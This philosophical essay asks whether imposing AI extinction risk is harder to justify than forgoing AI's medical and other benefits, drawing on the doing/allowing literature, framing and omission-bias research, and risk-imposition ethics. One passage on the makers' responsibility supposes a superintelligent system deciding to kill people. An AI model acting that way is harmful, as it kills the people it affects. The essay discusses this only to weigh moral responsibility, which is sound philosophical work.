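# Doing and Allowing Harm: Should Imposed AI Risk Be Judged More Strictly Than Forgone Benefits?

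## What is being compared when AI risk is set against forgone benefits?

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A person does harm by causing it through their own agency, and allows harm by failing to prevent harm that comes from another source. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and philosophers have argued for half a century over whether they are right. The same question now comes up in the dispute over advanced AI. Some people want to stop development because it could kill everyone, and their opponents answer that stopping would also lead to deaths.

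In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom responds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and wars and new biological weapons threaten many more. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might end much of this, so Bostrom thinks nobody has a safe option. In his view, humanity is more like a heart patient considering risky surgery than a player of Russian roulette.

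### The symmetry argument and the reply to it

Bostrom compares life expectancies and stops short of recommending a policy. But the point about the missing safe option also supports an argument about what people may do, for which "the symmetry argument" is a convenient name. In steps, it runs:

1. Building superintelligent AI would expose everyone alive to a grave danger whose size nobody can reliably state.
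2. Halting AI would also expose everyone alive to grave dangers whose size nobody can reliably state, because disease, ageing, war and pandemics would continue and AI might have reduced them.
3. If exposing people to such dangers were enough to make a course of action wrong, both courses would be wrong.
4. There is no third course, and at least one of the two must be permissible.
5. So exposing people to such dangers is not enough to make either course wrong.

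The conclusion is modest. Someone can accept all five steps and still think that building superintelligence is a terrible idea, if they have a further reason, such as evidence that AI is the much greater danger. Premises 2 and 4 are also rougher than they look. Statisticians can count the daily deaths in premise 2 quite well, but nobody can say how many of them AI would have prevented, or give the probability of a war or pandemic that AI would have averted. Premise 4 leaves out delays and partial pauses, which are most of the options that Bostrom models.

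The reply disputes the use of the word "expose". A company that builds a dangerous system creates a danger that people did not face before. If nobody builds it, people face only the dangers they already had. A critic of AI development can therefore narrow the complaint to the claim that it is wrong to create a grave new danger for other people without a very strong justification. That complaint applies to building but seems not to apply to halting, so it escapes premise 3. It rests on a general claim, the asymmetry, that imposing a new risk needs a stronger justification than leaving an equal existing risk unreduced. The claim compares equal risks because preferring a small risk to a large one requires no special moral principle. People who accept the asymmetry may disagree widely about how much stronger the justification has to be.

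### What doing and allowing are, and what they are not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry by Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), gives two cases. In the first, a man drowns because someone pushes his head under water. In the second, a man who cannot swim is already in deep water and drowns because someone who could save him does not. Both men would have lived if the other person had acted differently, but the person who pushes does harm, while the person who stands by allows it.

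Philosophers have not agreed on exactly how to analyze the difference between doing and allowing harm. They have had more success separating it from other distinctions that often coincide with it. The following examples all come from the same entry.

Doing harm usually takes an action and allowing harm usually doesn't, but there are exceptions. An actor can do harm by failing to turn up and so spoiling a performance. If a benefactor phones an attorney to cancel a regular payment and a starving child then dies, the benefactor seems to have allowed the death, despite having acted. Some philosophers classify these cases differently. Halting AI would take a great deal of action, including laws, inspections and limits on computing hardware, but that alone does not show that the people enforcing the halt would be doing harm.

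Whether someone intends a harm is a separate question from whether they do it or allow it. A driver who swerves to avoid a group of people and runs over someone else has killed that person without intending to. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends the death but only allows it. If an AI system killed people, the fact that its makers never wanted the deaths would not show that they had merely allowed them.

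How hard a harm is to avoid also does not determine whether someone does it or allows it. Refraining from killing is normally easier than rescuing, but a rescue can be as easy as throwing a life preserver, and avoiding killing can be hard, as when a person whose light vehicle has lost its brakes must cling to a tree to keep it from hitting a pedestrian. So the losses from stopping, whether a company's business or a country's new medicines, do not determine who does harm and who allows it.

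The last confusion, between doing harm and making it certain, is the one most likely to cause trouble with AI. A poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals may kill the victim even though the poison had a 20% chance of failing. If only one person can water a plant and they leave it dry, they guarantee its death but still only allow it. So someone who kills has not merely let the victim die, even if death was unlikely beforehand. But low odds raise the separate question of whether creating a chance of harm should be treated the same as causing harm.

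Calling conduct "doing harm" does not imply that it is worse than allowing harm. Most people accept killing in self-defence, although it is a case of doing harm. Parents who don't feed their children allow them to die, which is among the worst things a person can do.

### Consequentialists, deontologists and constraints

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only by the value of their outcomes, so doing harm is no worse than allowing the same harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this would mean that nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians where that would reduce the total number of deaths in a war, and that there should be an outcry over the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

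Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their outcomes. Deontologists typically believe in constraints, which are moral rules against doing something to people that hold even when breaking them would bring somewhat better results. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of assassinating an elected leader whose bad policies will kill thousands, which most people think is still forbidden. People who work on AI safety usually call a constraint a "deontological bar". *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a contribution to their debate, describes the purpose of such rules as overriding consequentialist conclusions in practice. A person can also believe in constraints for consequentialist reasons. Alexander's own explanation is that would-be assassins are bad at predicting the consequences, and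 that society would collapse if people acted on such predictions.

Moderate deontology is the view that moral constraints give way when following them would sacrifice enough. AI is an especially hard case for moderates because the stakes are enormous both in the risks it imposes and in the benefits forgone without it.

### The dispute as people actually have it

A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably from early 2025, shows both sides of the comparison. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development alongside safety work, argued that many of his relatives could escape death or serious illness if AI speeds up medicine, and that they will probably die first if it arrives many years late. Another participant conceded that people alive today might have an interest in taking the gamble, but called it condemnable to impose the risk on humanity because one has personally judged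 it acceptable, and asked, "Who gave AI labs the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people?"

Barnett answered that he could see why this would trouble a deontologist, because deontologists attach importance to the difference between acts and omissions. He did not find that difference very compelling, especially in this context, and described his own approach as consequentialist, with room for personal attachments. The objector replied that the criticism had been deontological all along, and neither went on to argue whether the distinction is sound.

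The exchange also conflates distinct issues. "Who gave AI labs the right" is a question about permission and authority as much as about doing harm. "Act-omission" strictly refers to the distinction between action and inaction, and the phone call to the attorney suggests that this differs from the distinction between doing and allowing.

Barnett also resists the reply in a second way. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases the case for speed on faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products for people now alive, and writes of policies that "impose massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for the sake of speculative benefits in the far future. The word "impose" classes a halt as doing harm rather than allowing it. Someone who describes a halt this way can accept the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm,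 and reject only the assumption that it counts against building AI and in favour of halting.

Similar arguments divide the people who are most worried about AI. According to *What Deontological Bars?*, some campaigners for a pause suspect that a constraint forbids supporting any AI company, even the least irresponsible one, while some people who work with the companies suspect that a constraint forbids certain kinds of mass political campaigning. Alexander tentatively thinks that neither group is violating a constraint. Others make the complaint in everyday language. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the engineer Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

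### Why arithmetic does not settle it

Gambling with someone's life is a form of risk imposition, which means raising another person's chance of suffering harm. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström notes that no reliable probability exists for AI, but he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Newport reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom runs his calculations for every starting risk from 1% to 99%.

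The comparison depends heavily on how large the risk is. As a rough calculation, suppose that a ten-year delay would remove all the risk from AI, and that AI would otherwise have prevented every death during those ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die because of the delay. That equals the expected deaths from a just under 8% chance of killing eight billion people, so the delay saves lives on average only if the risk is higher than that. But both suppositions are extreme. If the delay removed only a fifth of the risk, the break-even point would be near 39%. If instead AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, it would be under 1%. Nobody knows any of these quantities precisely enough to settle the comparison, and the calculation leaves out future generations.

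Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one technical product. But he does not treat the figure as decisive, because decision theorists have long disputed how to handle expected values that combine a tiny probability with a vast loss.

People who cannot agree on the odds may still hope to agree on a risk-tolerance criterion, a rule for how much risk is acceptable and on what conditions. Häggström discusses a very simple one from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continuing with AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström declines to name a figure, but he adds the condition that developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. One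 way a criterion could treat imposed risks and forgone benefits differently is in who bears the burden of proof.

### Three things that a halt would cost

A forgone benefit is a good that people would have had with advanced AI. The term covers very different losses, and people on both sides of the debate tend to switch between them without saying so.

- **Deaths from existing causes.** These are the people who will die of cancer, heart disease or old age and whom AI-assisted medicine might have saved. Most of Barnett's argument about his relatives belongs here.
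- **Existing catastrophic risks.** War, engineered pandemics and other threats to civilisation would remain, and Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow. This is also Aaronson's ground for accepting 2%: so much else threatens humanity that the hope of rescue by AI is worth something.
- **Improvements to lives that are not in danger.** Barnett's product variety is the clearest example, along with much of the prosperity and flourishing that AI might bring to people who are already healthy and safe.

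The borders between these losses are not sharp. Prosperity that keeps a poor child alive, for example, belongs under the first heading. But a stranger in danger of drowning has a different kind of claim on a passer-by from a stranger who would enjoy a better boat, and adding all the losses into one total hides this difference. The first two losses are existing risks, which people face whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and the asymmetry concerns them directly. It is an open question whether the asymmetry applies with more force to the third loss or whether some other principle applies there.

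Other questions also remain open. The reply to the symmetry argument needs a reason why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. That reason must apply to chances of death as well as to deaths, even though almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. It must also fit a case where companies build, investors fund them, and a government may step in to stop them, which makes it far from obvious who is doing or allowing harm to whom. Would the eight billion people's consent change anything, and could anyone obtain it? If a stricter standard for imposed risk leads to more deaths on average, is that a sufficient reason to drop it? If the standard can be defended, someone still has to turn it into a numerical criterion and decide whether a government, which is responsible for its citizens' health as well as for the companies it licenses, may use it.

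## Why might doing harm be harder to justify than allowing it?

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones will inherit in the same way and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but he finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men, even though only Smith kills. Rachels concluded that if typical killings are worse than typical cases of letting die, other factors must explain why.

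If he was right, the reply to the symmetry argument fails. It would not matter that an AI company creates a new danger while a halt leaves old ones in place, and people would have to compare the dangers by size alone.

### What the bathtub cases leave open

The problem is the step from one pair of cases to a general rule. Shelly Kagan, who himself rejects the distinction, pointed out that this step relies on what he called the additive assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as the view that an act's moral status is the sum of separate positive or negative amounts, one for each factor. If that view were right, one well-matched pair would show how much a factor weighs in every case. But factors might multiply instead. Suppose that doing harm doubles the amount of good needed to justify it. Neither Smith nor Jones can point to any good, so both fall far short either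 way, and comparing them would not reveal the doubling.

Other matched pairs suggest that the distinction does matter. Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured people to hospital and passes a third person, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two passengers would die if the rescuer stopped to free him, so it seems permissible to drive on. Suppose instead that the boulder is blocking the road, and the rescuer can get through only by pushing it towards the trapped man. That seems wrong, although one person dies and two live in both versions. Rachels's method would have us conclude from the boulder cases that the distinction matters and from the bathtub cases that it doesn't, so something is wrong with the method.

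Smith and Jones may also be a poor test, because both men are so vile that it is hard to notice anything else about them. Richard Trammell likened comparing them to telling two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice. Frances Kamm suggests asking what it would be permissible to do to each man if it would bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones.

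Warren Quinn's answer to Rachels, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), is probably the best. Doing harm can be harder to justify than allowing it even if an unjustified killing is no worse than an unjustified failure to rescue. Quinn compares this to the police, who can justify entering a home without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, though an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. So Smith and Jones could be equally wicked and the asymmetry could still hold, because it concerns how good a reason someone needs, and neither man has a good reason.

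One of Kamm's trolley cases is closer to the comparison at issue with AI. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people accept switching. Derek Parfit concluded from this that the direction a threat is already heading gives no reason against redirecting it. Kamm's case has five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, the bystander could toss a coin, but it seems clear that they must leave the trolley alone. Like the asymmetry, the case compares equal harms. But it doesn't show how much the distinction matters, since the verdict would be the same if the distinction mattered only enough to break ties.

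Judgments about cases show only that people treat the distinction as important. A critic can reply that people are mistaken, and that caring about one's own innocence while others die is a kind of fetish. Defenders therefore need to explain why the distinction matters, and they have offered several reasons.

### Rights over one's own body

Philippa Foot started the modern debate in 1967. Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the chain of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the chain, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop it. Foot also classed removing an obstacle from the chain's path as allowing, which other philosophers dispute. In Foot's view, the moral difference comes from rights. Doing harm violates a negative right, which is a right against interference, while failing to help violates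 at most a positive right, which is a right to goods or services. Negative rights are usually harder to override. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the first half of Woollard's survey, quotes Foot's observation that people are not inclined to equate murdering someone for the price of a winter coat with withholding the same amount from a donation to Oxfam.

This approach can handle dangers that have not arisen yet. Quinn imagines a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The neighbour was in no danger beforehand, but the man still merely allowed the death. Woollard concludes that the fatal sequence of events must be suitably independent of what the agent does, but need not have begun before the agent acts. By the same reasoning, people who halt AI could be merely allowing deaths in a war that has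 not started. But "suitably independent" needs explaining, because the neighbour's death did depend on what the man did.

A more serious objection is that Foot's account leaves the puzzle unsolved. Her claim that negative rights are stronger than positive ones is close to the claim it is meant to support, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Quinn argued in two steps that negative rights are stronger than positive ones. First, if positive rights were stronger, it would be right to kill two people to save one. But the two would then be in mortal danger, and their combined rights to rescue would outweigh the one person's. Second, if the two kinds of right were equally strong, whether others may destroy someone's body would depend only on whether they stood to gain more than that person stood to lose. The person would have no real say, and their body would in effect belong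 to the community.

Frances Howard-Snyder replied that many other rules would also give people some say, such as rules that give special protection to the upper half of the body or to children. Those rules would be arbitrary, but Quinn has not identified what makes a rule against doing harm less arbitrary.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap. In the central example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and Bob pushes it down the slope, where it kills Victor. For Woollard, Bob does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the chain leading to the death. He merely allows harm if his behaviour is a background condition, like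 the absence of a wall that would have protected Victor. When Bob pushes the boulder, his behaviour intrudes on something that belongs to Victor, his body, and Woollard calls this an imposition. A duty to stop the boulder would be an imposition on Bob, because Victor's need would determine what Bob does with his own body and car.

The argument then depends on what it means for something to belong to someone. A car does not belong to its driver if anyone may take it apart whenever they need the parts more, or if the driver has to check before each trip that nobody else needs it more. Likewise, a body belongs to a person only if others may not damage it just because their need is greater, and the person has some freedom to refuse its use. A constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow harm meet these conditions, while special protection for the upper half of the body would not.

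The permission is limited. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's later book, notes that her account still requires people to make large one-off sacrifices in emergencies they are caught up in, and smaller regular contributions towards continuing need. So someone who accepts this defence cannot just ignore the people AI might save.

Blair objects that Woollard's test misclassifies some clear cases of killing. Suppose someone pushes an occupied car down a slope, and the car sets off a landslide that sweeps away the rock that would have stopped the car at the cliff's edge. Because the driver's death depends on the absence of the rock, the test seems to imply that the pusher only allowed the death. Woollard has answered that the death would still have depended on the push if somebody else had moved the rock. But Blair thinks a similar problem arises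 even for an ordinary stabbing, which kills by stopping blood from reaching the brain.

Consequentialists can make a more basic objection. They can agree that people need a good deal of control over their bodies, because life goes badly without it, but deny that anyone's body belongs to them in a way that takes priority over the greater needs of others. Woollard regards that denial as a very serious drawback, but some consequentialists will accept it.

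### Responsibility for one's own conduct

Samuel Scheffler starts from the agent instead of the victim. People who hold themselves to any moral requirement regard themselves as responsible for regulating their own conduct, which is something they do rather than merely allow. So they already attach special importance to what they do, and Scheffler argues that the content of moral requirements has to reflect this. A morality that only required people to make the best use of every opportunity to affect what happens would treat them purely as means of producing outcomes. We don't treat people that way when we blame them, since they can deserve blame whether or not it does any good.

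This is less than defenders of the asymmetry need. Someone who decides to let a child drown has also regulated their conduct, though badly. Jonathan Bennett insisted that choosing not to prevent a harm you could prevent is very different from having no connection with it. Scheffler concludes only that responsible agents need some distinction of this kind, without settling on one. Ingmar Persson finds something self-indulgent in any view that makes people care more about their own violations of rights than about everybody's.

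### The challenge from Kagan and Bennett

Kagan and Bennett doubt that any account of the distinction can both match how people sort cases and identify something that matters morally. On one natural test, an agent does harm rather than allows it if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. In Kagan's counterexample, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test classes the king as a killer, though he only let his brother die.

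Howard-Snyder describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots a man while a second assassin waits to fire if Sassan hesitates. Some tests classify a harm as merely allowed if it would have happened almost whatever the agent did. These tests imply that Sassan merely allowed the death, which is absurd. An AI company that expects a rival to build the same dangerous system is in a similar position. The rival's plans might affect whether the company is justified in building the system, but they do not turn doing harm into allowing it.

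On Bennett's account, people do harm when most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it, as when someone pours salt on a slug, and allow harm when most would have, as when someone leaves a slug in the path of a car. This sorts ordinary cases well, but it is hard to see why the number of available movements should matter morally, and Bennett concluded that the distinction does not matter morally in itself. He thought people overrate it because killing is usually easier to avoid than letting die.

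Woollard replies that the number of movements might matter, since a duty to move in one specific way restricts a person's freedom much more than a duty to avoid one specific movement. Bennett's account also fails in contrived cases. In one of Quinn's, any movement by a man named Henry will set off a bomb. Most of Henry's options lead to the explosion, so Bennett has to say that he merely allows a death if he waves his arm.

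Rejecting the distinction also creates a problem, because either killing to protect one's own projects becomes much easier to justify than people suppose, or everyone has to make constant sacrifices to save strangers. Woollard argues in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* that anyone who rejects consequentialism needs the distinction or a replacement for it. Supporters of AI who treat deaths from delay as equivalent to killings should expect to be asked whether they view the money they don't give to famine relief the same way.

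### Which grounds apply to an AI catastrophe

Bob does not want his boulder to kill Victor, and AI developers would not want anyone to die either. The rights that Foot, Quinn and Woollard describe do not depend on a wish to harm, so they protect people from developers just as they protect Victor from Bob. The lack of such a wish does affect blame, which Quinn thought depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard a right is to override. Developers who caused a disaster in good faith could be far less wicked than Jones, but they would still have needed a stronger justification than people who fail to cure a disease.

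The fact that the developers would die too does little to justify the risk they impose. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that bystanders who would not turn a trolley onto themselves are not permitted to turn it onto a stranger, and developers who share the risk at least avoid that objection. But the taxi driver who wants to jump the opening bridge also shares the risk, and his passengers still have a complaint. On Quinn's and Woollard's views, the complaint is that someone else decided what would happen to their bodies.

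The people at risk from AI are largely the people who might benefit from it, which is more awkward for these views. Victor gets nothing out of Bob's trip to the hospital, whereas a patient with an incurable disease might gain decades of life from AI. Kamm holds that victims have a stronger claim on what they have independently of an agent's help than on what they could have only with it, and that people who are merely allowed to die lose only what they could have had with that help.

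If AI kills a healthy child of eight and a person of eighty, the child loses perhaps seventy years that she would have had without any AI company's help, and the older person loses perhaps nine. Under Kamm's distinction, both have a weaker claim to any extra decades that AI medicine might have brought them. So the constraint against doing harm protects both of them, but it protects far more of the child's life. The older person has more reason to waive it, so it matters whether people have consented.

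Woollard's defence also leaves unclear whether the makers of a superintelligent system would have done harm if the system decided to kill people. Woollard notes that people do not usually say someone has done harm when the chain of events ran wholly through another's independent will. The system might count as such a will, and its makers' part in the deaths would then need separate treatment. Kamm argues that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, but that leaves open how responsible the makers are for the violation.

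Scheffler's argument covers developers, since they can regulate their conduct for reasons, but it also covers the officials who would order a halt, since they can do the same. Bennett's test might even favour the symmetry argument. A halt requires very specific laws, and most of what a government might do would not bring one about. So if AI would otherwise have prevented the deaths, the government would count as doing harm under the test.

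Quinn's and Woollard's arguments apply best to AI risk because they rest on a moral claim that every potential victim has, regardless of what the developers intend or what risk they run themselves. The arguments are weakest for people who already have little to lose and might gain a lot.

### Are the judgements a bias?

These arguments rely heavily on judgments about boulders and trolleys, and psychologists have found that such judgments can change with the wording. In the early 1980s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of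 deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind a loss more than an equal missed gain, and that the wording determines which they see. "Saved" suggests that everyone would otherwise die, while "die" suggests that everyone would otherwise live. Tamara Horowitz went further, arguing that when people distinguish doing from allowing harm, they are only reacting to losses and missed gains. Wording could have the same effect in the AI debate, where a writer can describe a long delay as failing to save hundreds of millions of people or as condemning them to death.

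Wording also affects people's judgements about trolley cases. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) reports a study by Petrinovich and O'Neill in which people approved more strongly of switching the trolley when the questionnaire described it as saving five rather than killing one, though they found it permissible either way. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave different groups different wordings, moral judgements shifted by half a standard deviation on average, or by 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. An effect of that size can change the verdict in a close case, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason why people object to pushing a boulder at someone.

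Kamm has two replies to the framing argument. The first is that the distinction survives when everybody faces a loss. Suppose poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and someone is driving five healthy people to get an antidote but can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, so loss aversion gives no reason to treat them differently, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. The second reply is that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the choice is described. The disease kills the 400 under both descriptions, so someone who picks the programme with the certain outcome only allows their deaths.

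Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, accepts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between losses and missed gains, but doubts that it is immune to framing. Kamm needs a theory of doing and allowing to call one description correct, and that theory is supposed to rest on intuitions that framing may already have influenced. Colombo also thinks the participants may have been applying the distinction themselves. The word "die" may have made the certain programme look like killing 400 people, so they gambled to avoid it. Colombo still sees no need to distrust intuitions about clear cases just because intuitions waver in borderline ones.

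Another body of research concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more severely than equal or greater harm from inaction. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the design, in which participants decide whether to vaccinate their own child at each possible vaccine risk from 0 to 10 in 10,000. People who cared only about the child's survival would accept any risk up to 9. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that most people stopped well short of that. Among those who stopped short, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. Parents who refuse a vaccine that kills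 6 in 10,000 leave their child with a risk of death two-thirds higher than if they had accepted it.

The same pattern appears in people's attitudes and choices about real vaccines. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine. They found that subscribers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. According to *Nudging Immunity*, a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman found that adults who showed the bias in made-up scenarios were also less likely to take a free flu vaccination.

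Baron and Ritov call the tendency a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals concerning outcomes. The deontological objection that not every moral goal concerns outcomes is weak here, because vaccination lowers the imagined child's overall risk, nobody suffers for anyone else's sake, and parents are entitled to decide. The accounts of Foot, Quinn and Woollard give parents hardly any reason to refuse, so those who do seem to be applying the distinction where it is no longer justified. Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when the researchers added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would otherwise have killed. This fits Kamm's view that victims have their strongest claim on what they would have had without help.

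Supporters of AI could use these findings to argue that omission bias leads people to overrate the harm of building AI and underrate the harm of going without it. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes the same argument about drugs and other methods for improving the mind. But Ritov and Baron stipulated that the vaccine was safer than the disease, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether building AI would lower anyone's overall risk.

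Missing information may add to the reluctance. Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* reports that people became even warier of the vaccine when they learned that the deaths would fall within a particular risk group and that no test could identify its members, even though the overall risk had not changed. Nobody knows the odds for AI, so some of the resistance to it could come from a dislike of missing information, which has little to do with doing and allowing.

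Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination studies demonstrate an omission bias. The broader finding, that people judge harmful actions more immoral than harmful omissions, has better support. In a scenario from a 1991 study by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Of 33 participants, 10 thought it worse to recommend the dressing than to keep quiet while the opponent chose it himself. The other 23 ranked neither as worse, much as people do with Smith and Jones. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), repeated an experiment from the 1991 paper with 313 participants and found the same asymmetry. FORRT, an open-science group, lists this as a success in its replication atlas, under the entry *Omission and commission in judgment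 and choice*.

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some indication of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Defenders of the asymmetry would probably hope for a stronger effect on decisions, because Quinn used the distinction to explain what people may decide to do and expected it to explain much less about blame.

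Colombo's 2024 paper offers an explanation that fits much of this evidence. People speak of doing harm when someone departs from what they regard as the normal course of events and the departure explains the harm, and of allowing harm when the main explanation lies elsewhere. Someone who poisons a drink departs from the normal course, but a bodyguard who withholds an antidote does not, because nobody normally expects an antidote. In everyday life these labels are a good guide to things that matter morally, such as whether a person meant harm or broke a social norm. Colombo therefore regards the distinction as a moral heuristic, a shortcut that usually gives the right answer although it has no moral importance in itself. It becomes less reliable when a case is unfamiliar or thinly described, or when norms conflict sharply.

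Advanced AI has all of these features, and people do not even agree on what the normal course of events is. People who see steady AI progress as normal will see a halt as the departure and will naturally write, as Barnett does, that it "imposes" harm, while people who see a world without superintelligence as normal will see the companies as departing from it. Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that moral disapproval itself affects whether people class conduct as doing or allowing, so each side may have chosen its label partly because of a verdict it had already reached. How obvious the label feels is therefore poor evidence for either side. Opponents of AI who want to rely on the asymmetry need to argue from an account of what people are owed, such as Quinn's or Woollard's, and show that building AI would violate it.

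## Does the distinction still hold when the harm is only a risk?

In most of the cases philosophers use to test the distinction, somebody certainly dies. Bob's boulder kills Victim, and Smith's cousin drowns. An AI company that builds a dangerous system creates only a chance of death. Quinn and Woollard argued that people may not destroy someone else's body just because their own need is greater. It is not obvious how that applies when the harm may never happen.

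In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why a right not to be killed cannot include a right against any increase, however small, in the chance of being killed. Anyone who drives a car slightly raises the risk of death for everyone else in town, so such a right would forbid driving and make society impossible. But *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) points out that a morality of rights cannot treat imposed risks as generally unobjectionable either. Some philosophers have concluded that the problem is insoluble.

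Supporters of AI can use the difficulty to their advantage. People who judge imposed risks more strictly than forgone benefits still drive cars and cook with gas, so they already accept that people may impose some risk of death on strangers without asking. They need to explain why AI is different, and it is not enough to say that AI could kill people who never agreed to it, because the same is true of driving.

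It is also unclear whether a risk by itself wrongs anyone. Stephen Perry discusses a poison in the air of a workplace that gives about a quarter of the exposed men a serious lung disease. Each man either has the traits that make him vulnerable or lacks them, so the 25% figure describes the group and the limits of our knowledge, not any one man's situation. Perry concludes that a risk is not itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein thinks it is, separately from any harm that follows. Perry does hold, however, that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in the lives themselves. Even if Häggström's taxi driver jumped the opening bridge and landed safely, his passengers would have a serious complaint. Defenders of the asymmetry need only that complaint, whichever theory of harm is right.

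### Is there a probability too small to matter?

The obvious fix is to set a probability below which imposing a risk violates no right. Nozick saw that this fits badly with how people think about rights. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial. Since a harm can violate a right however small it is, a minimum probability seems arbitrary. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that a slight chance of a large harm need not be treated like a slight harm, but he objects that theories of rights provide no basis for deciding where to set the threshold.

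A single cut-off also ignores how much is at stake. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine someone about to press a button that brings a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just under the cut-off. The person then learns that the button has the same probability of killing a million people instead. Clearly they should reconsider. So we couldn't use a cut-off suited to driving to judge a technology that might kill everybody.

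A cut-off also fails to explain some cases in which someone makes an existing danger worse. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, describes a driver who speeds up while approaching a pedestrian who is already in danger because the road is slippery. If that danger was already above the cut-off, the cut-off cannot explain what is wrong with speeding up. Similarly, the fact that people already face wars and pandemics does not justify adding to their danger.

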